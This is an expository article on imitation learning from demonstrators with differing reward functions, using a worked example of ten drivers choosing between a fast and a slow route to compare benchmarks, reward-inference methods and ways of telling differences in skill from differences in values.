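# Imitation learning from demonstrators with different reward functions: whose preferences an imitator should satisfy

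## The problem: one imitator, several demonstrators who want different things

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of someone else doing it. Engineers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula that scores it. Driving is the usual example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of the things a driver trades off (following distance, speed, pedestrians, lane changes) and wrote that, although they could both drive, they doubted they could confidently specify the trade-off. People teach a young adult to drive by demonstrating, and machines can be taught the same way.

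The demonstrator is the person or system whose behaviour the learner observes. The imitator is the learner, or the behaviour it learns. Abbeel and Ng considered a single expert, in which case a good imitator is fairly clearly one that does about as well as the expert by the expert's own standards. When several demonstrators have different standards, it is much less clear what a good imitator is, because behaviour that suits one demonstrator may be a nuisance or a danger to another.

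Large datasets now usually come from many people. *COBALT* (Agarwal, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports collecting more than 7,500 robot demonstrations in five days from over 50 inexperienced operators in nine countries. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) releases 3,553 hours of people steering two-armed robots through 195 tasks, with an anonymous ID for each operator. Developers also tune language models on the writing of many people. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of data as cases where each contributor acts on a different, often unstated, idea of what is good.

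### Decision processes, policies and rewards

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the probability of starting in each state. For a driver, the state might be the current stretch of road and the action the next turn. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models the roads around Pittsburgh this way, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions.

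A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is one recorded trajectory from a demonstrator. The pooled demonstrations, or the pool, are all the demonstrators' demonstrations combined into one dataset.

To represent what a demonstrator wants, the theory adds a reward function, the numerical score that the demonstrator implicitly gives to behaviour. Nobody records this score, so the learner must work from the demonstrators' actions, either guessing the reward function or doing without it.

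To make demonstrators' rewards easier to infer, much of the work on this problem assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured quantities such as minutes on the road or risk of a crash. A trajectory with features f₁, f₂ and so on earns w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each demonstrator has their own fixed weights but the features are the same for everyone. When the features are things people want less of, it is easier to use a cost function, which is the reward with its sign reversed, so that smaller is better. The linear form is perhaps less crude than it looks. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* that if the reward is a neural network, the features can be everything up to its last layer.

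Because reward is linear in the features, a policy's expected reward is the demonstrator's weights times the policy's expected features. Two policies with the same expected features are therefore worth the same to any demonstrator, whatever the weights. Linearity also makes randomised policies easy to score. Abbeel and Ng mix two policies by tossing a biased coin once, at the start, and following the chosen policy to the end. The mixture's expected features are the average of the two policies' expected features, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

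### Ten drivers and two routes

Ten drivers have to make the same journey, and each can take one of two routes. We write each route as (minutes, risk), with risk on an arbitrary scale. The fast route is (10, 6) and the slow route is (20, 1).

Eight of the drivers are type A, with cost weights (1, 0.5) on minutes and risk. Their cost is 10 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 13 for the fast route and 20 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 20.5 for the slow one, so they take the fast route. The other two are type B, with weights (0.2, 2). Their cost is 2 + 12 = 14 for the fast route and 4 + 2 = 6 for the slow one, so they take the slow route. A type A driver will accept one more unit of risk to save anything over half a minute, while a type B driver would have to save more than ten minutes.

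| Route (minutes, risk) | Cost to a type A driver | Cost to a type B driver |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (10, 6) | 13 | 14 |
| Slow (20, 1) | 20.5 | 6 |

Costs in this table can be compared down a column but not across a row. Multiplying both of B's weights by ten would turn B's costs of 6 and 14 into 60 and 140 without changing any of B's choices. So the fact that 14 is close to 13 doesn't show that the fast route is nearly as good for B as for A. Adding costs across drivers requires a further argument about units.

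Ziebart and colleagues studied a real, larger version of this example using taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They tracked 25 drivers for twelve weeks, split the traces into about 13,000 trips, and described each path by 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors, and fitted one "collective utility function" to all the drivers. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely path shared 79% of its distance with the path the driver took, against 72% for a model that just looks for the quickest route. The model predicts routes fairly well, but that is little evidence of whether each of the 25 drivers would have liked the route it recommends. In the ten-driver example, a model that always predicts the fast route is right on eight trips out of ten, but if it chose the routes, the route cost for every type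 B driver would rise from 6 to 14.

### Cloning the actions or inferring the reward

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as prediction. For each state in the pool, the learner adjusts its policy to make the demonstrator's action more probable. It needs no reward function and no model of how the world responds. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model works the same way. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training as raising the probability of the token the expert wrote.

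Cloning does not take into account who the demonstrator was. *REALM* (2026), a work on fine-tuning with many annotators, criticizes cloning for treating all demonstrators as equally expert. Cloning also treats them as wanting the same thing. Trained on the ten drivers, the policy takes the fast route with probability 0.8, or always if it must commit to one action. Where actions are continuous, such as the angle of a robot's joint, the policy's action can fall between those of the demonstrators. According to *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025), robot operators have varying preferences, and conventional cloning frequently collapses their data into an average, often producing unstable actions.

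On a trip with many junctions, a cloned policy chooses at random again at each one, so the car may go fast on one stretch and cautiously on the next. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that, even when no policy beats any of the experts on every objective at once, the policy cloned from their pooled data can be worse on every objective than some other policy, by a margin that no amount of data removes.

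In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then looks for a policy that does well by it. This is difficult because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Type A's choice of the fast route shows only that a unit of risk matters less to them than two minutes do, and Type B's choice shows that it matters more to them. Weights of zero explain both choices, but they would explain any other choice too. The only non-zero weights that make both routes optimal treat a unit of risk as exactly as bad as two minutes. A driver with those weights would be indifferent between the routes, but no driver in the pool is indifferent.

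Abbeel and Ng avoid the ambiguity by matching the imitator's expected features to the expert's, which guarantees equal performance even if the inferred weights are wrong. Applied to a pool of demonstrators, the technique matches their average. Inferring rewards and cloning actions are also more similar than they seem. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of one inverse reinforcement learning method, so a fine-tuned language model contains an implicit reward for every token. If so, a model fine-tuned on a thousand people's writing contains one such reward function for all of them.

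### Three benchmarks

We can judge an imitator by how closely it behaves like its demonstrators or by how well it does on their reward functions. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) draws this distinction and takes the second view, treating the demonstrator as a resource and reward as the goal. This view is more useful when demonstrators differ, because each can judge the same behaviour by their own reward function. It leaves open what they should compare that behaviour against.

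The most personal comparison is with the demonstrator's own demonstration. The imitator should serve each demonstrator at least as well as they served themselves, which means a cost of at most 13 for a type A driver and at most 6 for a type B driver. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter goal, behaviour that is at least as good as every demonstration on every feature, and allows each demonstration to have its own weights.

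A more modest standard compares the imitator with the average of the pool, as each demonstrator would score it. Type A drivers would score eight trips at 13 and two at 20.5, an average of 14.5. Type B drivers would score the eight at 14 and the two at 6, an average of 12.4. Including the eight other drivers in the dataset more than doubles type B's threshold, although type B's preferences haven't changed.

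In *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) argue that averages are too weak a target, because an imitator can match them without supporting the distinct kinds of behaviour in the pool. They use stochastic dominance to compare whole distributions instead. For every reward level, first-order dominance requires the imitator to be at least as likely as the pool to reach it. For a type A driver, the cost must then be 13 or less on at least 80% of trips, and never more than 20.5. For a type B driver, it must be 6 or less on at least 20% of trips, and never more than 14.

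We can check this more concretely by drawing a hundred trips from the imitator and a hundred from the pool, then looking for a one-to-one pairing in which the driver finds the imitator's trip at least as good in every pair. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) counts pairs in much this way to compare an improved policy with the cloned policy it started from.

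| Benchmark | Type A driver | Type B driver |
|---|---|---|
| Own demonstration | expected cost at most 13 | expected cost at most 6 |
| Pool average | expected cost at most 14.5 | expected cost at most 12.4 |
| Pool distribution | 13 or less on at least 80% of trips, never above 20.5 | 6 or less on at least 20% of trips, never above 14 |

With only two routes, matching the pool average and matching the pool distribution are the same requirement. They differ if there is a third route whose features are (12, 5), the mean features of the pool. An imitator that always takes this route gives type A drivers a cost of 14.5 and type B drivers a cost of 12.4, which matches the pool average for both types. It doesn't match the pool distribution for either type, because no type A driver ever gets a trip with a cost of 13 and no type B driver ever gets one with a cost of 6.

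A developer who promises that the imitator will be no less preferable than all of the demonstrators could mean any of these. For a type B driver, the promise could mean an expected cost of at most 6, an expected cost of at most 12.4, or a cost of 6 on one trip in five with no guarantee below 14 on the rest. The own-demonstration benchmark is the most demanding here only because both types chose well. If a type A driver had got lost and incurred a cost of 30, the imitator could easily meet that driver's benchmark.

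All three benchmarks treat each demonstrator's reward function as final, but Noothigattu and colleagues assume that the teachers' weights are noisy copies of one true set, and they judge the imitator by that set. The average of the pool is then a reasonable target, because following a randomly chosen teacher comes fairly close to the best possible policy when the noise is small. They prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. They also warn that the aggregate may not be coherent behaviour when rewards differ greatly. Ten trips are too few to tell whether A's and B's weights are noisy copies of one correct trade-off between time and risk, or whether A and B are two kinds of people with different preferences.

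### Why no single policy can match every optimal demonstrator

Most demonstrators would probably ask for the own-demonstration benchmark, but it is often impossible to meet. If each demonstrator already behaves optimally by their own reward function, and no single policy is optimal for all of them, then any policy the imitator chooses will give at least one demonstrator a lower expected reward than their own policy does.

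To prove this, let Rᵢ(π) be the expected reward of policy π to demonstrator i, and let πᵢ be the policy that i followed. Suppose some policy π satisfies Rᵢ(π) ≥ Rᵢ(πᵢ) for every i. By the optimality assumption, Rᵢ(πᵢ) is the most that i can get from any policy, so Rᵢ(π) must equal it. Then π is optimal for every demonstrator, which the other assumption rules out.

This problem does not depend on linear rewards, the amount of data or the learning method. It would remain even if the learner knew everyone's reward function exactly. Randomising does not solve it either. If the imitator takes the fast route with probability p, its expected cost is 20.5 − 7.5p to type A and 6 + 8p to type B, so p = 1 is best for A and p = 0 is best for B.

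The argument does not apply to the two pool benchmarks, because some policy always meets them. One such policy picks a demonstrator at random from the pool at the start of the trip and does what that demonstrator would do until the end. Its rewards have the same distribution as the pool's under any reward function. For the ten drivers, this policy gives p = 0.8, with expected costs of 14.5 and 12.4.

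Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, observe that one machine cannot perfectly match the preferences of several people who differ. They maximise a social welfare function, which combines several people's rewards into one number. Ziebart and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that an imitator often cannot strictly improve on all demonstrations, and instead minimise subdominance, a measure of how far it falls short of that improvement.

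The own-demonstration benchmark can be met only if the set-up changes. If the imitator can identify which driver it is carrying, it can take the fast route for A and the slow route for B, which amounts to having two policies. If it must use one policy, the demonstrators must have left room for improvement. Suppose a road with features (12, 1.5) was open all along and none of the ten had found it. Its cost is 12.75 for type A and 5.4 for type B, so a single policy that takes this road leaves everyone better off than their own demonstration did. The new road is slower than A's route and riskier than B's, so some knowledge of the weights is needed to tell that it is good enough for both. Without any information about the weights except that nobody likes delay or risk, the imitator would need a road that takes at most 10 minutes at a risk of at most 1 to guarantee that nobody is worse off.

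How much room for improvement real demonstrators leave is an empirical question. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) draws on the theory that people often settle for behaviour that meets their personal level of aspiration rather than seeking the optimum, which would leave a good deal of room. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated task in which a robot places a nut on a rod. Demonstrations by two inexperienced operators lasted on average 1.93 times as long as those by two experienced ones, which suggests room for improvement, at least in speed. However, a longer demonstration is not necessarily worse, since a type B driver deliberately takes twice as long as a type A driver.

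## Finding out whether demonstrators differ in skill or in values

Two of the ten drivers took 20 minutes over a journey that the other eight finished in 10. The recorded features of their trips are (20, 1) whether they missed a turning or took the slow road because they dislike risk. Their trips deserve little weight if they missed a turning, because they would rather have driven differently, but full weight if they dislike risk, because the trips then show what they want.

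A developer has to settle whether demonstrators differ in skill or in values before applying any benchmark, because each benchmark scores the imitator by the demonstrators' own reward functions. Mistaking either difference for the other makes drivers worse off. If the developer discards two type B drivers as incompetent, the imitator always takes the fast route, which is worse for type B drivers. Suppose instead that all ten drivers are type A and two of them got lost. If the developer mistakes their slow trips for a preference, the imitator will take the slow route on one trip in five, raising everyone's expected cost from 13 to 14.5.

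### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even flawless behaviour doesn't fully determine a reward, because adding terms that depend on the state and cancel out along a trajectory changes no decision. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more extreme example: setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it fits any behaviour perfectly. The same work mentions watching how a person's behaviour changes across environments as a possible remedy. A driver who chooses between many pairs of roads, each with a different trade-off between time and risk, gradually reveals how they weigh the two.

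That remedy relies on the driver choosing well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They model a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and so includes all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the policy. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

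Here are four accounts of a driver who takes the slow route.

| Cost weights (minutes, risk) | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| (0.2, 2), a type B driver | takes the route with the lowest cost |
| (1, 0.5), a type A driver | takes the slow route whatever it costs |
| (0, 0), a driver who wants nothing | takes the slow route out of habit |
| (−0.2, −2), a driver who enjoys delay and danger | takes the route with the highest cost |

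Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as a scientist normally would, doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces both. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The account in which the driver wants nothing and acts from habit is hardly more complex than the policy. The account in which the driver enjoys danger and always chooses badly is about as simple as the type B account, because the two differ only by a pair of minus signs.

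A realistic account of a person is probably longer than these degenerate ones, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann note that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer the claim about length as a conjecture with qualitative support. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on that conjecture, though it does assume a reasonable programming language. That result alone is a serious problem, since an imitator with the sign wrong would seek out delay and danger.

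### Assumptions that separate reward from planning

To get further, the learner needs beliefs that observation cannot supply, about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People evidently share some of them, because they often agree about who is being foolish. One such assumption, "Nobody likes delay or danger", eliminates the last row of the table.

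Another assumption is that people choose well except for random slips. In a common version of the maximum entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where β is the driver's precision. The slow route costs a type A driver 7.5 more than the fast one, so they take it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(7.5β)). With β = 1, this happens about once in 1,800 trips. As β falls to zero, the probability rises to one half but never higher, so under this assumption carelessness alone cannot make a type A driver take the slow route more often than the fast one.

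But people also make systematic mistakes. A type A driver who has never heard of the fast road takes the slow one every time, and the model would attribute this to a dislike of risk.

Information about how a person decides can help when their actions fit more than one reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same call. Anyone who could read Alice's decision procedure could tell them apart, provided that the part labelled "estimate from cards" really does estimate her chances from the cards. With drivers, the nearest equivalent is to ask what they were thinking about at the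 junction.

### One reward, varying skill

Much of the work on mixed-quality demonstrations makes one strong normative assumption, which is that all demonstrators want the same thing and some are better at getting it. (The like-minded teachers of Noothigattu and colleagues are a close relative, with the errors in the teachers' weights.)

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, model each demonstrator as a mixture of two shared policies, one optimal and one suboptimal. Demonstrator i's expertise, αᵢ, is the fraction of their state-action pairs that come from the optimal policy. To estimate it, the learner starts with random guesses for the αᵢ and trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each pair. If demonstrators differ in expertise, knowing who produced a pair helps predict whether it is optimal, and a formula converts the classifier's output into the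 probability that it is. The learner then resets each αᵢ to the share of that demonstrator's pairs that are more likely than not to be optimal, and repeats the process. A reinforcement learning stage trains the imitator to seek out pairs that are likely to be optimal.

The method recovers skill accurately when its assumptions hold. With six simulated demonstrators whose expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the average error in αᵢ was below 0.004 on every task. On a task with a four-legged simulated robot, the imitator received a reward of 6,085, against 1,744 for the best competing method without quality labels. When expertise ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, the errors grew to between 0.03 and 0.13, but the imitator still received 5,932. However, Pan and colleagues built every demonstrator by mixing data from an early and a late version of one agent, trained on one reward function, so the experiment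 didn't test the method on demonstrators with different reward functions.

In the ten-driver example, the method would sort the trips into fast and slow without knowing which kind is optimal. The labels can come out inverted, so Pan and colleagues ask an expert about a handful of state-action pairs, though one query works about as well as five. The two type B drivers receive an expertise of 0 if the expert is a type A driver, but the other eight receive 0 if the expert is type B, even though they are the majority. The normative assumption about whose values count therefore comes from the query.

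In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the developer declares an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of optimal, instead of estimating skill from the data. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this feasible set. Kim and colleagues prove that it can approach the set of reward functions that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' weaknesses differ enough.

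One test used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. Under the inferred reward, the truly optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. A maximum entropy baseline barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted the pooled demonstrators' habits. Another test used a small language model and five demonstrators who each knew one arithmetic tool. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the baseline.

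The guarantees assume that the declared limits don't exclude the true reward. If each driver's weights are scaled to add up to 1, the weight on risk, w, is 0.33 for type A and 0.91 for type B. The fast route costs 10 − 4w and the slow route 20 − 19w. If the developer declares that the fast drivers are perfect and the slow drivers may be up to 5 units from optimal, w must lie between 0.33 and 0.67, which includes type A's value but not type B's. Swapping the two declarations gives a range from 0.67 to 1, which includes only type B's value.

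Allowing everyone 5 units keeps both, but the learner must still choose one reward function. Kim and colleagues choose the one that most separates the average demonstrator from a poor baseline, and suggest using uniformly random actions as the baseline if there is no natural one. For the ten drivers, this rule gives w = 0.33, exactly type A's weight, and the imitator always takes the fast route. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues treat them as settings to tighten gradually while monitoring performance on validation data. Measuring that performance again requires a choice of values.

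*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) uses an earlier, more flexible model of each demonstrator. It assumes a true reward r, but demonstrator i acts on r + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a personal error, and chooses with precision βᵢ. The learner repeatedly adjusts εᵢ until the model reproduces the average features of that person's demonstrations. It lowers βᵢ when the model's policy scores better than the demonstrations on the reward the person seems to be pursuing, and raises it when the policy scores worse. It fits r to everyone's demonstrations, giving more weight to precise demonstrators.

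In a simulated grid, across 121 combinations of precision and accuracy, this method improved on ordinary maximum entropy learning by an average of 30.3%. On two Atari games with a mixture of human and simulated play, it beat a standard inverse reinforcement learning method by 17% and an earlier cloning method by 41%. But Beliaev and Pedarsani note that the solution isn't unique, because a shared reward of zero with a separate εᵢ for each person also fits the data. They discourage this solution by penalizing large personal errors.

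If the fit recovers every driver's weights exactly and the penalty is on squared errors, the shared weights are the average over the ten drivers, (0.84, 0.8). Under these weights, the fast route costs 13.2 and the slow route 17.6. The model therefore treats type B drivers as undervaluing time and exaggerating risk. This result depends on the scale chosen for each driver's weights, because a driver's choices determine only the product of their precision and their weights. Giving type B drivers weights of (2, 20) and a tenth of the precision predicts the same choices but moves the average to (1.2, 4.4), which favours the slow route.

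### A common task and a personal strategy

The εᵢ in r + εᵢ could also be a preference. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) writes each demonstrator's reward as Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢR̃ᵢ, where R₀ is a task reward that everyone shares, R̃ᵢ is a reward for a particular strategy, and αᵢ here is the strategy's weight. Tennis players, for example, all want to win, but some rush the net and others wait for a mistake. Apart from the weight, this is the same equation as r + εᵢ, but Chen and colleagues keep the personal term that Beliaev and Pedarsani discard. They even suggest that their model might be used to capture suboptimality.

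Their normative assumption is that every demonstrator puts the task before their strategy and does it nearly optimally. A penalty keeps the strategy rewards small, so that the task reward, R₀, captures what the demonstrators have in common. In a simulated task of balancing a pole in 20 different styles, the learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for a method that pooled the styles. On a one-legged hopping robot, the correlations were 0.943 and 0.89. The researchers also had ten people guide a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of balls, and with its best stroke it returned 90%.

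*Better Than Diverse Demonstrators* (Xue, Chen and Gombolay, 2025) extends the split to demonstrators who are also unskilled. For each strategy, the learner fits a rough reward and policy, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy, and fits a curve to the resulting decline in performance. This yields examples of better and worse behaviour within a single strategy. The learner then fits the task and strategy rewards to all the curves together. The method assumes that noise worsens performance, which rules out a demonstrator who always chooses badly, like the one in the last row of the table above.

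Their results include direct evidence that mistaking differences in strategy for differences in skill makes the learned reward less accurate. An existing method for unskilled demonstrators, trained on each of two hopping strategies separately, learned rewards with correlations of 0.933 and 0.916 with the true reward. When it was trained on both together, the correlation was only 0.578, compared with 0.949 for the split model. On a simulated running robot, a policy trained on the split model's task reward scored 3,540, nearly three times the demonstrators' average of 1,208. The main tests used only two strategies, and each demonstration was labeled with its strategy. A later section covers methods that cluster demonstrations by intention when these labels are missing.

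Whether type B drivers lack skill depends on what the task is. If the task is to arrive, both routes accomplish it, and the trade-off between time and risk is part of a driver's personal strategy. If the task is to arrive quickly, type B drivers are bad at it. In the simulated experiments the simulator supplied a true task reward, but nobody supplies one for a road trip. Using the penalty to find the shared part of the rewards doesn't settle the question either, because the objective of Chen and colleagues has one term for each strategy, not one for each person. With a squared penalty and equal weights, the shared part of A and B would be (0.6, 1.25), and the slow route would be slightly better, at 13.25 to 13.5 (lower is better). Counting each driver once gives the (0.84, 0.8) of the previous method, which makes the fast route better. An imitator that follows the full reward Rᵢ avoids this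 problem, but it has to know who is in the car.

### Signs of a mistaken diagnosis

None of these methods can verify its own assumption, so a developer needs other evidence. A good place to start is the residuals, the trips that the fitted model predicts badly. Suppose each of the ten drivers makes the journey ten times, and 20 of the hundred trips are slow. If these were random slips by equally skilled drivers, each driver would have about two, and the chance that all 20 would belong to just two drivers is about one in 10¹⁹.

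Clustering by person is not enough to establish a difference in values, because poor drivers also drive poorly on most of their trips. Consistency is stronger evidence, because a type A driver who makes only random slips has less than one chance in a thousand of taking the slow road ten times out of ten, however careless they are. In Beliaev and Pedarsani's terms, a consistent type B driver has high precision and a large personal error. This should concern anyone using their method, because their grid experiments showed especially large gains when precision was high and accuracy was low. The personal error was a real error in simulation, but among people the same pattern could easily be a preference that the method is removing.

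Checking what a demonstrator gains by deviating can also help distinguish a lack of skill from different values. Suppose a lost driver takes 27 minutes at a risk of 6. The fast route is quicker and no riskier, so no one who dislikes both delay and risk would prefer the lost driver's trip, however they weigh the two. A type B driver's trip is slower than the fast route but safer, so a preference for safety could explain it. Subdominance, explained in a later section, uses comparisons like this to discount weak demonstrations.

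Changing the trade-off between the roads gives a sharper test. Suppose the slow drivers are offered a new journey where the choice is between (10, 2) and (25, 1). Under type B's weights, the fast road now scores 6 and the slow road 7, where lower is better, so a driver with those weights should switch. A driver who takes the slow road out of habit, or because they can't handle the fast one, will stay on it. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, some incompetent planner could also produce this switch, but it would be odd for its mistakes to match type B's weights so closely.

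Disagreement confined to certain states is more ambiguous. If type B drivers brake, steer and park like everyone else and differ only where time conflicts with risk, general clumsiness is a poor explanation. But ignorance can also affect behavior in only some states. In Kim and colleagues' grid experiment, the demonstrators moved well except where they didn't know about a shortcut. To separate ignorance from preference, one can tell the demonstrator about the shortcut and see whether they take it.

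The most direct evidence comes from showing demonstrators the imitator's behaviour and asking whether they would accept it. A type B driver who knows the fast road and how much time it saves, but still refuses it, is hard to describe as unskilled. It is also worth asking the eight fast drivers about the risk. They may have weighed it and accepted it, or they may never have thought about it, in which case the majority made the mistake. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses this problem. A robot can't tell from demonstrations alone whether a person who seems indifferent to a feature really is. The paper's method generates plain-language questions that draw the person's attention to the doubtful feature, then collects a few new demonstrations. In a study with a physical robot, this produced rewards closer to what participants wanted than other kinds of feedback did.

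People's answers to such questions can be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values shift with details as trivial as the order of the questions. New demonstrations made after the explanation are therefore a useful check. If the eight drivers still take the fast road after someone points out the risk, and the two still take the slow one after someone points out the extra time, the developer has good reason to treat the difference as one of values.

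## Matching the average demonstrator

The simplest way to learn from a pool is average matching, which treats the pool as the record of one demonstrator. The learner computes the mean features of the pooled demonstrations and looks for a policy whose expected features equal them. If everyone in the pool wants the same thing, the imitator then does as well as the pool, and nobody has to know what they want. The same mathematics applies when people want different things, but it gives them a much weaker guarantee.

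### From equal features to equal reward

In a task with many steps, the theory usually discounts the future: a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is below 1. A policy's expected features, μ(π), are then the expected discounted sum of the features along its trajectory. If the reward is linear with weights w, the policy's expected reward is w·μ(π). Abbeel and Ng compare this with an expert whose expected features are μ_E:

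|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If the weights w have length at most 1 and the imitator's expected features are within ε of the expert's, then its expected reward is also within ε of the expert's. This holds for every such w, so the learner doesn't have to find the right one.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a matching policy by starting with an arbitrary policy and picking the weights on which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a collection, and picks new weights on which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin. It repeats these steps until that margin is ε or less. Then it mixes the collected policies, drawing one at the start of each trip, to bring the mixture's expected features as close as possible to the expert's.

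For the ten drivers, the target is the pooled mean of 12 minutes and 5 units of risk, or (12, 5). Suppose the learner starts with the fast route, (10, 6). The pool averages two more minutes and one unit less risk, so the learner's first guess is a reward of 2 per minute and −1 per unit of risk, scaled to length 1. This reward describes a driver who enjoys long journeys. The best policy for that driver is the slow route, and taking the fast route 80% of the time and the slow route 20% gives exactly (12, 5). The learner has matched the pooled mean using a reward function that none of the ten drivers holds.

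Often many policies match the pool's mean features. If there is a third road with features (12, 5), the imitator can take it on any fraction of trips, as long as it splits the rest 80 to 20 between the fast and slow roads. The maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues picks the matching distribution that spreads probability most evenly over paths, which makes each path's probability proportional to exp(reward). The learner fits the reward weights by adjusting each one in proportion to the gap between the pool's mean features and the model's, until they match. With all three roads, the fitted policy takes the fast road on 50% of trips, the middle road on 38% and the slow road on 12%, and has the same expected costs as any other matching policy.

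The guarantee applies to the matching policy but not to the reward function that the learner fits. If the data cover only the fast and slow roads, a learner that starts from zero weights and adjusts both in proportion to the gap ends with a cost of about 0.11 per minute and −0.055 per unit of risk. These weights reproduce the 80 to 20 split, but on a new map they would assign a lower cost to the more dangerous of two equally quick roads. Data from many different roads make this error less likely. Even with sensible weights, a policy that minimises the learned cost no longer matches the demonstrators' average. Ziebart and colleagues (2022) note that a developer can minimise it anyway to get performance that no demonstration achieves. In the ten-driver example, the policy would take the fast route every time, because that route has the lower learned cost.

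Feature matching is still in use. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) presents a method that learns the features from data and moves the policy directly towards the expert's, without fitting an explicit reward function. The method's guarantee requires features rich enough to express the expert's reward or, with a pool, every demonstrator's reward. If the ten drivers' records contained only minutes, a road with features (12, 9) would match the pool perfectly. Its cost would be 16.5 instead of 14.5 for type A drivers, and 20.4 for type B drivers, well above their cost of 14 for even the fast route.

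### What each demonstrator receives

Now let demonstrator i have weights wᵢ, and let fⱼ be the features of demonstration j in a pool of n. An imitator that matches the mean gives demonstrator i an expected reward of

wᵢ·μ(π) = (1/n) × (wᵢ·f₁ + wᵢ·f₂ + … + wᵢ·fₙ)

An imitator that matches the average demonstrator therefore gives each demonstrator the value of the average demonstration under their own reward weights. If all the demonstrators share the same weights, this value is the average of what they achieved for themselves, but if their weights differ, it includes other people's behaviour, scored by the weights of a demonstrator who didn't want that behaviour.

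For the ten drivers, these are the pool averages, 14.5 for type A and 12.4 for type B, compared with 13 and 6 for their own demonstrations. Both types do worse, and the cost for type B, the minority, more than doubles.

With two groups, each group's loss is the other group's share of the pool times how much worse the other group's route is for them. Type A loses 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5, and type B loses 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. These losses are in different units, but we can compare them as percentages of the difference between each group's better and worse routes. Type A drivers lose 20% of that difference, while type B drivers lose 80%. If type B made up only 5% of the pool, its drivers would lose 95%.

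The shares are of demonstrations, not people. If every type A driver recorded two trips and every type B driver one, type B's loss would rise to 13.1 even though the drivers were the same. A demonstrator can also shift the mean by exaggerating, as a later section discusses. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, points out that losses like these can accumulate. A user in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

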